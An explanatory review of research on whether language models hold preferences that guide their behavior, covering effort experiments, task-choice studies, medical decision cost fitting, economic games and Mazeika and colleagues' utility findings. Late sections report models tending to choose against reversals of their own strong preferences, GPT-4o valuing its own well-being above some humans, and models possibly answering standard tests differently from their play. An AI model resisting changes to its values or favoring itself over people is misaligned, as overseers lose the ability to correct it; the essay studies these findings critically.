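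Nobody has run the same contest with people. A third reader asked for this comparison, and the researchers agreed it would be useful but said they couldn't afford it. Many people who sincerely prefer saving 60 pandas to saving one cockroach might still write the same essay for either prize, especially if they always write as well as they can. Without human results, it's hard to say how much a real preference should improve the essays.

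### Does helpfulness training hide preferences?

Slama and colleagues suggest that training may mask the effect of preferences on performance. Developers reward models for doing any task users give them as well as possible, so a mild preference between two charities could barely affect a model's work, even if it clearly affects the model's advice.

The simplest version of this explanation is that models already do their best on every task. This seems true of some tasks. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even the most forceful prompt the researchers could think of did not raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Null results on such tasks are weak evidence about motivation because no incentive could have improved the scores, although a model could still have done worse for an outcome it disliked. BoolQ, GAIA and Cybench also have right answers, so they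 may have the same problem. The four writing tasks do not, since urging clearly improved the results.

A more plausible version is that training teaches models to adjust their effort to the user's instructions and to ignore other reasons for trying harder. This would explain why models do better work when urged to try harder but not when offered a prize involving pandas. It also fits the difference between advice and performance, because a helpful model reveals its ranking when a user asks for a recommendation, while a user who asks for an essay wants a good one whatever the prize.

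Slama and colleagues also suggest that there may be few preferences for training to hide, because the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which can produce consistent answers without affecting behavior much. They think this probably explains their own results. If helpfulness training does hide preferences, versions of a model with less of it should work harder for outcomes they rank higher, whereas reducing it should make no difference if the rankings are only associations. Slama and colleagues recommend testing this, and also testing models on ambiguous requests, where it is less clear what would help the user.

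Zhou and Ackerman's results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because all the models they tested had been trained to follow instructions. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost. The results do show that a high-ranked outcome doesn't currently work as an incentive in ordinary writing tasks, which is enough to reject a prediction that it will.

### When models rate the task itself

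Another reader of the post objected that models do have preferences that drive their behavior, citing *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In a separate session, the models chose between two tasks, expecting to carry out the one they chose. When a model picked the same task both times it was asked, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Language models graded the finished work, and the earlier ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 on average. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports often stop predicting behavior when they come from a separate conversation, but these ratings still predicted it.

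The researchers who ran the writing experiment gave two replies. First, they were testing preferences inferred from choices between pairs of outcomes, and others had presented these preferences as evidence of human-like values. Second, a model's rating of how much it likes a task may in effect be a prediction of how well it will do, whereas their experiment kept the task fixed and changed only the outcome.

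The second reply convincingly explains the correlation with performance. The tasks include counting from one to a billion, physical actions and requests that raise legal or ethical problems. Models give such tasks low ratings and could hardly do them well. The type of task explains 68% of the variation in the ratings, and when models broke their motivation down into parts, one of the two main factors combined mastery with lack of fear. A correlation of 0.33 across such different tasks could arise entirely from differences in difficulty. The reply doesn't show that the choices reveal no preferences, because a model that avoids tasks it can't do well still shows a practical preference.

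Nahum and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence to it. Sentences that called the task meaningless or futile reduced the quality of the work in all five models. Sentences meant to motivate the models raised the models' ratings but had mixed effects on the work. These results fit the writing experiment better than the correlation does. The sentence about futility includes the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try, just as urging is an instruction to try harder.

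The researchers did find that threatening a loss of money consistently led to longer answers, and in four of the five models it improved performance and effort more than promising \$1,000 did. Some incentives can therefore affect how well or how hard a model works. But they didn't measure how the models ranked gaining or losing money against other outcomes, so we can't tell whether a fitted utility function would have predicted the effect.

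### Choosing what to do

The task ratings predicted a model's choice of task more convincingly than they predicted the quality of its work. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) studied such choices over longer sessions and added prices. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, using three phrasings 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI, language and creativity.

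Each model then explored a virtual building, described in text, with four rooms of 20 letters each. The model replied to every letter it opened. One room had letters about the topics the model had named, another had coding problems, the third had repetitive chores, and the fourth had letters that criticized and belittled the model. After a tour of the building, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or stop to think.

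In the first condition, the model could move around freely. In the second, it received 200 coins after reading four letters and had to pay to enter rooms from then on. The room with its favorite topics cost 20 coins, coding and chores cost 10 each, and criticism cost 2. In the third, the model earned coins for entering rooms, from 2 for the favorite topics to 20 for criticism. Each model completed ten sessions per condition, and there were 90 sessions in total.

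If a model has a stable preference for its favorite topics and also gives some weight to coins, it should visit those topics less often when they become expensive, but more often than coins alone would justify. A model that continued the habits of the first few minutes would ignore the prices, and one that wanted only coins would keep returning to the room full of criticism. Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said they liked and what they did, though the agreement was closer in some models and conditions than in others.

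This test is more demanding than another questionnaire because the model makes many choices in a row and has to deal with the consequences. But the prices test the preference only weakly. The fee is for entering a room, not for reading, so a model can pay 20 coins once and then read the letters on its favorite topics. The rooms are also very different. It is easy to guess that a model would rather discuss consciousness than read insults, but a preference for one philosophical topic over another would be harder to predict.

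The stated interests are also a short list of favorites, not utilities fitted to choices between pairs. A closer test of fitted utilities would fill the rooms with topics from across a model's ranking, including some ranked next to each other, and use the size of the utility gaps to predict how much the model will pay. Tagliabue and Dung were instead looking for measures of welfare that might apply to AI systems. They are uncertain whether they succeeded, partly because the same Claude models answered a questionnaire about well-being differently after irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word.

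## Utilities fitted to decisions in diagnosis and in games

When a model chooses between a restored wetland and a stadium in an A-or-B question, it gets whichever it picks. Most practical decisions have uncertain results, so they depend on what the decision maker believes as well as on what it wants. Suppose a language model diagnoses a patient with heart disease. If it thinks the probability is 80%, the diagnosis makes sense as long as missing a case is more than a quarter as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the probability is 10%, missing a case has to be more than nine times as bad. In general, diagnosing the disease has the lower expected cost when

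$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of disease, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative (a missed case) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive (a false alarm). The same diagnosis therefore fits very different utilities, and a researcher who doesn't know $p$ can't tell them apart.

Researchers have dealt with this by asking the model for its probability, inferring the probability from its other answers, or designing a task in which the prompt reveals everything the model needs to know. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) presents a statistical model that estimates probabilities and utilities together from choices. The statistical model assumes that the same formula relates every option's description to the probabilities.

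### Three costs and one patient

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability directly. They gave four models (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) short descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, in the case of crying infants, colic. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted the model as deferring if it said it could not make a decision.

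They describe a model's preferences in each medical domain by three costs:

$$\ell(a,\theta) = c_{FP}\,\mathbb{1}[a=1,\theta=0] + c_{FN}\,\mathbb{1}[a=0,\theta=1] + c_{D}\,\mathbb{1}[a=\text{defer}]$$

Here $a$ is the decision (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), $\theta$ is the patient's true condition, $c_D$ is the cost of deferring, and each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The expected loss $\bar\ell(a)$ is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing illness, $p\,c_{FN}$ for diagnosing health and $c_D$ for deferring. A logit rule turns these losses into choice probabilities:

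$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\bar\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\bar\ell(a')}}$$

Suppose the fitted losses are 4 for a false positive, 12 for a false negative and 1.5 for deferring, and the model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of heart disease. The expected losses are then 3.2 for calling the patient ill, 2.4 for calling her healthy and 1.5 for deferring. The formula predicts that the model defers 63% of the time, calls her healthy 26% of the time and calls her ill 11% of the time. Deferring has the lowest expected loss whenever the estimated chance of heart disease is between 12.5% and 62.5%.

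Doubling all three costs would make the predicted choices more consistent without changing which option has the lowest cost. The researchers therefore interpret only the ratios between costs. Here, the cost of a false negative is 3 times that of a false positive, and the cost of deferring is 0.375 times that of a false positive.

### What the match rates mean

Yamin and colleagues score a fit by counting how often the model made the decision with the lowest expected loss. They compare the fitted costs with costs the model stated, either for the condition in general or for each patient. For the last column below, they added the probability the model had given in the other conversation to the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

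| Model | Fitted costs | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

The match rates for fitted costs measure fit rather than prediction, because the researchers estimate the costs from the same decisions they score. Reusing the decisions probably inflates the rates only slightly, since each fit adjusts three numbers to hundreds of decisions.

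A more serious problem is that some models almost always defer, so a rule that always predicts deferral would also score well. A deferral cost near zero gives this rule, and several fitted costs are near zero, which the researchers attribute to near-constant deferral. They don't report how often each model defers, so we can't calculate how much the fitted costs improve on a constant guess.

The diabetes results suggest that the improvement is sometimes close to zero. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's diabetes decisions match the fitted costs 98.6% of the time and its stated costs 0% of the time. This would happen if GPT-5 nearly always deferred and deferring was never the best choice under its stated costs. Excluding diabetes lowers GPT-5's average match rate from 82% to 77% and DeepSeek-R1's from 73% to 66%. A constant guess might explain part of these lower figures too.

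The comparison with stated costs also favors the fitted costs, because only they can adapt to how often a model defers. In addition, the question about general costs asks what the costs *should* be in a clinical decision support system, not what the model's own decisions imply. It describes deferring as sending the patient for further testing, but the decision prompt only asks whether the model can decide. A model could reasonably assign a high cost to testing and still answer that it can't make a diagnosis from four facts about a patient.

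A small disagreement about the cost of deferring can have a large effect on the score. Deferring is never the cheapest option, whatever the probability, if its cost is above

$$\frac{c_{FP}\,c_{FN}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

In the worked example, this limit is 3. If a model's decisions imply a deferral cost of 1.5 but it states a cost of 3.5, its stated costs would mispredict every deferral, even if the other two were exactly right. The low scores show that the stated costs predict these decisions poorly. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scores below the 33% expected from picking one of the three decisions at random, which is easier to explain by a mismatch between its stated and implied deferral costs than by an inability to report its priorities accurately.

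### Whether the stated probability is the one behind the decision

The fit assumes that the model decides using the probability it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a companion paper by Yamin and several of the same colleagues, tests this assumption with the same models and conditions. If the reported probability includes all of the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should provide no further information about this. For example, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of diabetes, those it diagnoses as diabetic should have diabetes no more often than those it diagnoses as healthy.

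All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, so the models' decisions contain information that their reported probabilities leave out. The decisions usually add only a little. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, adding the decision made no difference, which is further evidence that this model gives nearly the same answer for every patient.

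In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether models shift toward decisions suited to a patient who is ill as the reported probability of illness rises. The models clearly did so in nine combinations, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the pattern.

Both tests allow errors to have any utilities, but these utilities can't depend on the individual patient. Without this restriction, any set of decisions would fit some utility function, as happens when every repeat of a preference question counts as a separate outcome.

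Random errors in the reported probabilities would have little effect on the fitted costs. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias would matter more. If a model reports 20% but acts on 10%, and is undecided between diagnosing illness and health, the fitted cost of a missed case will be four times that of a false alarm, when it should be nine times.

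### New costs and new probabilities

A fit that separates beliefs from preferences should also predict what happens when only one of them changes. Yamin and colleagues tested this with two interventions. In one, the decision prompt included the penalty for each error and for deferring. In the other, it included the true probability of illness, estimated from patient records or from a clinician's statistical model.

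For each new set of costs $c^{(k)}$, they predicted the percentage by which the prompt would reduce the total loss:

$$\widehat\Delta_k = 100 \cdot \frac{L_k\big(a(p,\hat c)\big) - L_k\big(a(p,c^{(k)})\big)}{L_k\big(a(p,\hat c)\big)}$$

Here $a(p,c)$ is the list of decisions a perfect decision maker with probabilities $p$ and costs $c$ would make, $\hat c$ is the model's fitted costs, and $L_k$ adds up the losses under the new costs, given which patients were actually ill.

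In the worked example, the fitted losses favor deferring for the patient with a 20% chance of heart disease. Suppose the prompt instead sets the losses at 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 2 for deferring. The expected losses become 0.8 for diagnosing illness, 1 for diagnosing health and 2 for deferring, so the predicted choice is to diagnose illness. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that choice results in a loss of 1, compared with 2 for deferring.

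The predicted and actual reductions have a correlation of 0.56 across models, conditions and cost functions, so the predictions explain about 31% of the variation in the actual reductions. They are real forecasts because they use no decisions made after the intervention. However, the fitted costs may contribute little to this accuracy. Their only role in the formula is to reproduce the model's original decisions, which the researchers had already recorded. The fitted costs would add nothing if another forecast did equally well by using those recorded decisions and assuming that the model will follow the new costs.

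Predictions were much worse for the intervention that supplies true probabilities. The formula for this intervention keeps the fitted costs and replaces the model's probabilities with the true ones, and its predictions have a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. The negative sign may not mean much. Each model made only one set of decisions per condition with the true probabilities, and the researchers scored these 16 sets under several cost functions, so the data points aren't independent. But the results provide no evidence of the positive correlation that the method needs.

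The fitted costs seem to have failed because they changed with the prompt. Models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from the other conversation, which should have added no new information. Perhaps the models treat "Can you make a decision?" as a question about whether the prompt contains enough information, and a stated probability makes it seem that it does. If so, the deferral cost measures a reaction to the prompt more than a judgment about the value of caution.

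Yamin and colleagues also refitted the costs to the decisions made after each intervention, which gave correlations of 0.91 for the cost prompts and 0.75 for the probability prompts. Three costs can therefore still describe the new decisions fairly well, but nobody could have calculated these correlations before the models made those decisions. The difference between 0.56 and 0.91 suggests that many forecasts went wrong because the models only partly adopted the costs they were given. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

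### Predicting decisions when the prompt states the costs

More recent models seem better at adopting stated penalties for errors. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, each model made three probability judgments and 13 yes-or-no decisions. For 12 of the decisions, the prompt stated the stakes as a probability threshold, as penalties for errors or as a bet.

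Instead of trusting the reported probability, the researchers treat the belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 that influences all 16 answers. For the decisions with explicit stakes, they use

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the probability above which "yes" is the better answer, $\alpha$ is a general lean toward "yes" and $\beta$ measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, $\tau$ is 20%. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=5$, a model whose belief is 30% should say "yes" 94% of the time, and one whose belief is 10% should do so 2% of the time.

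This study properly tests its formula on unseen decisions. The researchers fitted the formula to decisions under two of the three descriptions of the stakes and predicted those under the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the other. They inferred the model's belief about each test case from its other answers about that case. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions when both the description and the domain were new. Predictions were much worse for weaker models, which also responded differently to equivalent stakes and often needed a higher probability to say "yes" to a bet.

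These results show that capable models can apply a utility function given in the prompt. They don't show what utilities the models would use if nobody specified any, which Yamin and colleagues tried to measure. The tasks also had no option to defer, and the fitted utilities were least stable for deferring. A follow-up, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), trains a model to keep its reported belief and apply the decision rule implied by the stated utilities across eight equivalent descriptions of each case.

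Smolin and Wilder also found that when two models reasoned about a case several times before giving a probability, about half the variation in their answers depended on which piece of reasoning came first. If a model is asked for a belief and a decision in separate conversations, the probability it states may therefore differ somewhat from the belief it uses to decide. This mismatch would lower the match rate of even a perfectly fitted set of costs.

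### Preferences and errors in three games

Games add another difficulty because a player's move may depend on what it expects others to do and on how far ahead it plans. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) reduce uncertainty about the player's expectations by pairing each model with a scripted partner and disclosing the script in the prompt. They then estimate preferences and decision errors together.

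Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games of one to five rounds. In every round, each player received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
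- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource. Heavy use lowers the returns for both players and can make the resource collapse.

The choices also affect an environmental score, which never adds to anyone's earnings. The researchers describe what a player values by

$$U = \frac{\theta_m M - \theta_{eq} G + \theta_{env} E}{10}, \qquad M = (1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y, \qquad G = |X-Y|$$

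where $X$ is the model's total earnings, $Y$ its partner's, $M$ a weighted average of the two, $G$ the gap between them and $E$ the environmental score. The weight $\theta_m$ measures concern for earnings, and altruism $\theta_a$ is the share of that concern that goes to the partner. A positive $\theta_{eq}$ represents a dislike of inequality and a negative one a liking for it. The weights satisfy $\theta_m + |\theta_{eq}| + \theta_{env} = 1$.

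Suppose a one-round public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner for each token contributed, the partner contributes nothing, and the environment isn't affected. If the model keeps all 10 of its tokens, both players end with 10. If it contributes them all, it ends with 6 and its partner with 18. A selfish model ($\theta_m=1$, $\theta_a=0$) gets a utility of 1.0 from keeping and 0.6 from contributing, so it keeps the tokens. A model that weighs both players equally ($\theta_a=0.5$) gets 1.0 from keeping and 1.2 from contributing, so it contributes. But if half the total weight goes to equality and the rest is split evenly between the players, keeping gives 0.5 and contributing gives 0, so the model keeps the tokens.

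Keeping everything is therefore consistent with both selfishness and a dislike of inequality. If the model starts 10 tokens ahead, the two motives favor different moves, because contributing narrows the gap from 10 tokens to 2. The researchers created 500 scenarios per game, varying the starting positions, returns, partners and environmental effects so that the motives would sometimes favor different moves.

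### The error terms

Selfishness isn't the only possible reason for a low contribution. A model might want to benefit its partner but overlook how the partner will react in the next round. Abels and colleagues allow for five departures from perfect play:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ | Precision: how reliably the model picks moves with higher value |
| $\delta$ | Discount factor: how much weight future rounds get |
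| $\omega$ | Probability of considering only the current round |
| $b$ | Tendency to repeat the previous move (negative for switching) |
| $\epsilon$ | Probability of a lapse, in which every move is equally likely |

For each move $a$, they calculate one value that takes later rounds into account, $q_{\text{full}}(a)$, and one for the current round alone, $q_{\text{one}}(a)$. Either value gives a set of choice probabilities,

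$$p_r(a) \propto e^{\beta q_r(a) + bR_a}$$

where $r$ is "full" or "one" and $R_a$ is 1 if the move repeats the last one and 0 otherwise. The final prediction combines them:

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

In the example, contributing everything has a utility 0.2 higher than contributing nothing under the model that weighs both players equally. Ignoring lapses, the odds of contributing everything rather than nothing are about 2.7 to 1 with a precision of 5, and about 22,000 to 1 with a precision of 50. A lapse rate of 5% adds about half a percentage point to the probability of each of the 11 moves.

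The researchers use Bayesian statistics to estimate the preferences and error terms together. If two explanations fit the moves about equally well, the estimates show this as uncertainty instead of attributing everything to preferences. But the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't fully separate a model's preferences from its decision process.

### Standard instruments mispredict play

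The models also completed 15 preference tests, ten of them from research on people. A model might, for example, divide money between itself and a passive recipient, or choose between keeping tokens and retiring carbon emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and the recipient's money about equal weight in the tests (an altruism weight $\theta_a$ near 0.5) and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, their altruism weight was close to zero and their environmental weight was usually much lower. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings.

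In a one-round public goods game with equal returns and no environmental effect, a player with $\theta_a = 0.5$ and no concern for inequality should always contribute everything, while a selfish player should contribute nothing. The researchers compared predictions from the utilities fitted to the tests with actual play in the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

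Poor planning can't explain a gap that persists in the last round. One possibility is that the models recognize the standard tests and answer as a considerate person would. Similarly, when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models stopped making offers. The situations also differ, since a passive recipient in a test may seem to deserve more generosity than a scripted partner who can exploit a contribution.

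### Predicting new scenarios and new games

To get a wider range of preferences, the researchers gave the models 24 personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment or someone who wants a larger gap between rich and poor. Twenty-three of them correspond to definite weights in the utility function, and the last cares about none of the outcomes. The fitted weights correlated fairly closely with the intended ones, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. There were exceptions, such as the persona that cares only about the environment. Its environmental weight should be 1, and it averaged 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

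Abels and colleagues tested predictions on scenarios left out of the fitting data, keeping all repetitions of a scenario together. They report improvements over four simpler models rather than absolute accuracy. The full model predicted choices better than a model that assumed perfect play with the intended preferences. It also predicted better, on every measure and in every game, than a version that kept the intended preferences but estimated all five error terms. The fitted preferences therefore contain information about play beyond what is in the persona instructions.

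Estimating preferences while assuming near-perfect play also gave worse predictions. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that allows for almost no errors assigns almost no probability to any surprising move. But it also predicted the actual move less often, so the error terms do more than make the predictions less confident.

None of the four alternatives always predicts the same move. In the public goods game, a selfish player never gains immediately from contributing when returns are below one token, so always predicting a contribution of zero could do well for some personas. A comparison with always predicting each persona's most common move would show how much of the accuracy requires a utility function.

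To test transfer, the researchers fitted the model in one game and used it to predict play in another without refitting. They compared its predictions with those of a perfect player with the intended preferences. The transferred model predicted moves correctly more often in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse in the public goods game from the common-pool game. Models fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games, perhaps because that dilemma combines a personal cost of contributing with the risk of a shared loss.

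### Preferences or habits?

The transferred model takes both its preferences and its error terms from the first game, so the results don't show how much each contributes. The error terms, precision and lapses, mainly affect how confident a prediction is and don't change which move is most likely on their own. The perfect player gives almost no probability to a mistake, so allowing for errors could by itself explain the large improvement in the probability given to the actual moves. Abels and colleagues make the same point about this measure.

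Predicting more moves correctly is better evidence that preferences transfer, because the move predicted as most likely has to change. Preferences can change it, but so can discounting, planning only one round ahead and repeating the last move. Correlations between games also favor preferences. Across personas, the weights fitted in one game correlate with those fitted in another about as strongly as the intended weights do, and sometimes more strongly. Some of the models' departures from their instructions therefore recur from game to game, especially in the weight on inequality.

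Two further comparisons would help separate the contributions of preferences and shared habits. The first would combine the intended preferences with the error terms from the first game. If it did as well as the full transfer, shared habits would explain the improvement. The second would combine the preferences from the first game with error terms typical of all the models. If that did as well as the full transfer, the improvement would come from preferences.

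The transfer results also average over the 23 personas with definite preferences and leave out the models without instructions. A persona's priorities appear in the prompt of both games, so its preferences are unusually likely to stay the same. Without instructions, the three models were close to selfish in every game, but the weight they put on the environment varied. For these models, a fitted utility function would need to predict moves better than simply assuming that they maximize their own earnings.

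## What good prediction shows about a model's goals

Mazeika and colleagues take the good fit of utilities as evidence against the common view that language models have no values and only repeat biases from their training text. They conclude that larger models have value systems "to guide their actions", but they are more cautious about goals, writing that such systems are "potentially leading to emergent goal-directed behavior". The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, was less cautious in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, describing models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

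Neither text spells out how to get from prediction to goals, but the argument seems to need four premises:

1. One ranking of outcomes predicts the model's choices.
2. The best explanation is that the model orders outcomes by value, and that this ordering is its own.
3. The ordering guides what the model does.
4. A system guided by such an ordering has goals.

One ranking predicts the winner in most held-out pairs, but it predicts how often each option wins less accurately. If the answers come from several orderings, the argument can still hold, but it would then show that the model has several sets of values. The overall ranking can hide these separate orderings. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B rank people similarly overall in the moral dilemmas, although some of their component orderings disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have different overall rankings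 but some similar components.

### Whose ordering is it?

The statistical models that fit moral choices also fit answers to factual questions, so a good fit does not by itself show that a language model's choices express values. In Chawla and colleagues' mixture fits, one ordering accounts for Gemma 3 12B's judgments of which of two US cities is larger, but its choices about whom a runaway car should kill require about two orderings.

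A model can sort cities by population if it has a rough idea of their populations, so nobody takes this ability as evidence of its goals. It may sort outcomes by desirability in the same way. "Which would you prefer?" would then be a request for another ranking, like "which city has the greater population?" This would also explain why accuracy rises with model scale, since more capable models know more and are better at sorting.

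Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models' choices have far more structure than a collection of simple biases. This is a good reply to the claim that the choices are unrelated quirks. But a list of cities sorted by population has the same structure, so structure alone can't distinguish values from knowledge.

Evidence from inside the models has a similar limitation. Mazeika and colleagues compare the utilities that probes read from a model's activations to findings in other species, citing a study of dopamine responses. But a model that can compare the sizes of two cities must also compute something about the size of each, and a probe could presumably read that too. Steering experiments, which changed the task a model chose, are stronger evidence, but they don't show whether the direction added to the activations represents what the model wants or what it takes to be the better answer.

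If models are sorting outcomes by desirability, they may have learned what is desirable from text about what people want. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become substantially more similar with scale, which fits this explanation. They call this pattern utility convergence and suggest that it is caused by pre-training on overlapping data. They compared every pair of models using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in exam scores, and found that utilities differ less among the more capable models.

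We would expect the models' utilities to converge if the models were all estimating the same thing. Suppose each model's utilities consist of a shared estimate of what people want plus its own errors. If the errors vary as much as the shared part, the utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors shrink to a third of that size, the correlation rises to 0.9. The models would increasingly agree without valuing anything, just as their rankings of cities would become more alike as they learned more geography.

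Mazeika and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss convergence as training data bias. They respond that utilities matter more than simple biases because a system can maximize them. This assumes that the ordering guides action, which is a separate premise. Their response would be stronger if they argued that a shared origin doesn't make values any less real. People who grow up in the same town often learn similar values from the same sources, but still hold those values as their own.

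Some findings are also hard to explain as knowledge of what most people prefer. In Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, GPT-4o values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. Few people would agree. Chawla and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the moral rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, both from Google. The smaller model may just be worse at estimating human opinion, but that is a large difference for two models that presumably learned from much of the same text.

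AI systems that value themselves highly are familiar characters in fiction, however, so the ordering may belong to a character that the model plays. One model can produce several orderings with only a one-sentence change to the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question, and fitted utilities for more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders have a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Llama 3.3 70B played all of them, and we wouldn't conclude that it holds both Sanders's values and Trump's. When the prompt names nobody, the model still plays a character, the assistant that developers trained it to play.

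Whether the preferences belong to the model or to the assistant character seems to make little difference to risk, because users mostly interact with the assistant, and its preferences matter if it acts on them. But the distinction affects prediction, because a prompt that changes the character can also change the preference ordering, as it did when Gemma 3 27B played an evil persona.

High held-out accuracy is no help in choosing among these explanations, since all of them predict it. Other experiments could help:

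- A researcher could ask a model about each pair twice, once about its own preference and once about what most people would prefer. If utilities fitted to the second set of answers predicted the first set as well as its own utilities did, there would be no need to assume that the model has preferences of its own.
- Developers could train copies of the same base model to play different assistants. Any part of the ordering that survived in all the copies would be hard to attribute to a single character.
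- To test whether the ordering is only a skill at sorting, a researcher could look for its effects when nobody has asked for a comparison. Knowing the populations of cities doesn't make a model work harder for residents of large ones, but valuing an outcome might make it work harder for that outcome.

### Does the ordering guide action?

The evidence is mixed on whether the ordering guides action. When the largest models answer in their own words, they name the option with the highest fitted utility more often than not. Rankings of organizations by impact predict which one a model will recommend to a donor and which ones it hesitates to recommend. Rankings fitted to written replies predict which of two values wins in longer conversations, at least when the ranking places the two far apart. But GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abstract rankings of values don't predict which values win in dilemmas.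 Utilities fitted to standard preference tests predict more generosity in games than the models show. Models' accuracy hardly changes when a higher-ranked organization stands to gain from correct answers, and a higher-ranked prize has no detectable effect on the quality of their writing.

Most of the successful predictions come from tasks in which someone asks the model to compare options, so its answer is close to another report of the same ordering. The clearest failures come from tasks in which the model could have favored an outcome without being asked. We would expect roughly this pattern if the fitted utilities reflected a skill at sorting options rather than goals. The main exception is refusals, which the utilities do predict, although the low-ranked organizations may just be the controversial ones.

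Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models choose against changes to their own preferences. A system with a goal usually has a reason to protect it, since a version with a different goal would pursue something else. For each pair of outcomes that a model had ranked, the researchers wrote a new outcome in which the model's preference had flipped. They fitted utilities to these reversals along with the original outcomes. The larger the model, the more it tended to choose against reversals of its strong preferences in particular. Mazeika and colleagues call this concerning but add that it doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

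A simpler explanation for the dislike is that reversing a strong preference can describe a future that sounds worse to almost anyone. After such a reversal, the model might prefer an asteroid devastating Earth to receiving a kayak, whereas reversing a weak preference might only make it prefer a parrot to a kayak. A model that rated futures by how bad they sound would give the same answers even if it had no tendency to protect its preferences. A better test would give the model some apparent control over its own retraining and check whether it used that control.

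The same caution applies to reassuring results. Mazeika and colleagues labeled the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and found that larger models tend to rank outcomes involving coercive power low. These rankings don't show that the models would pass up such power if they could gain it.

### What it takes to have a goal

Suppose two programs use the same formula to score chess positions. One displays the score when a user enters a position, and the other plays chess by choosing moves that lead to high scores. Both would give the same answer when asked which of two positions is better, so a researcher would fit the same utilities to both, even though only the second is trying to win. Most of the evidence on language models would look the same for either kind of program. It therefore matters whether an account of goals implies that a model has them if it ranks outcomes consistently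 but never acts to bring them about.

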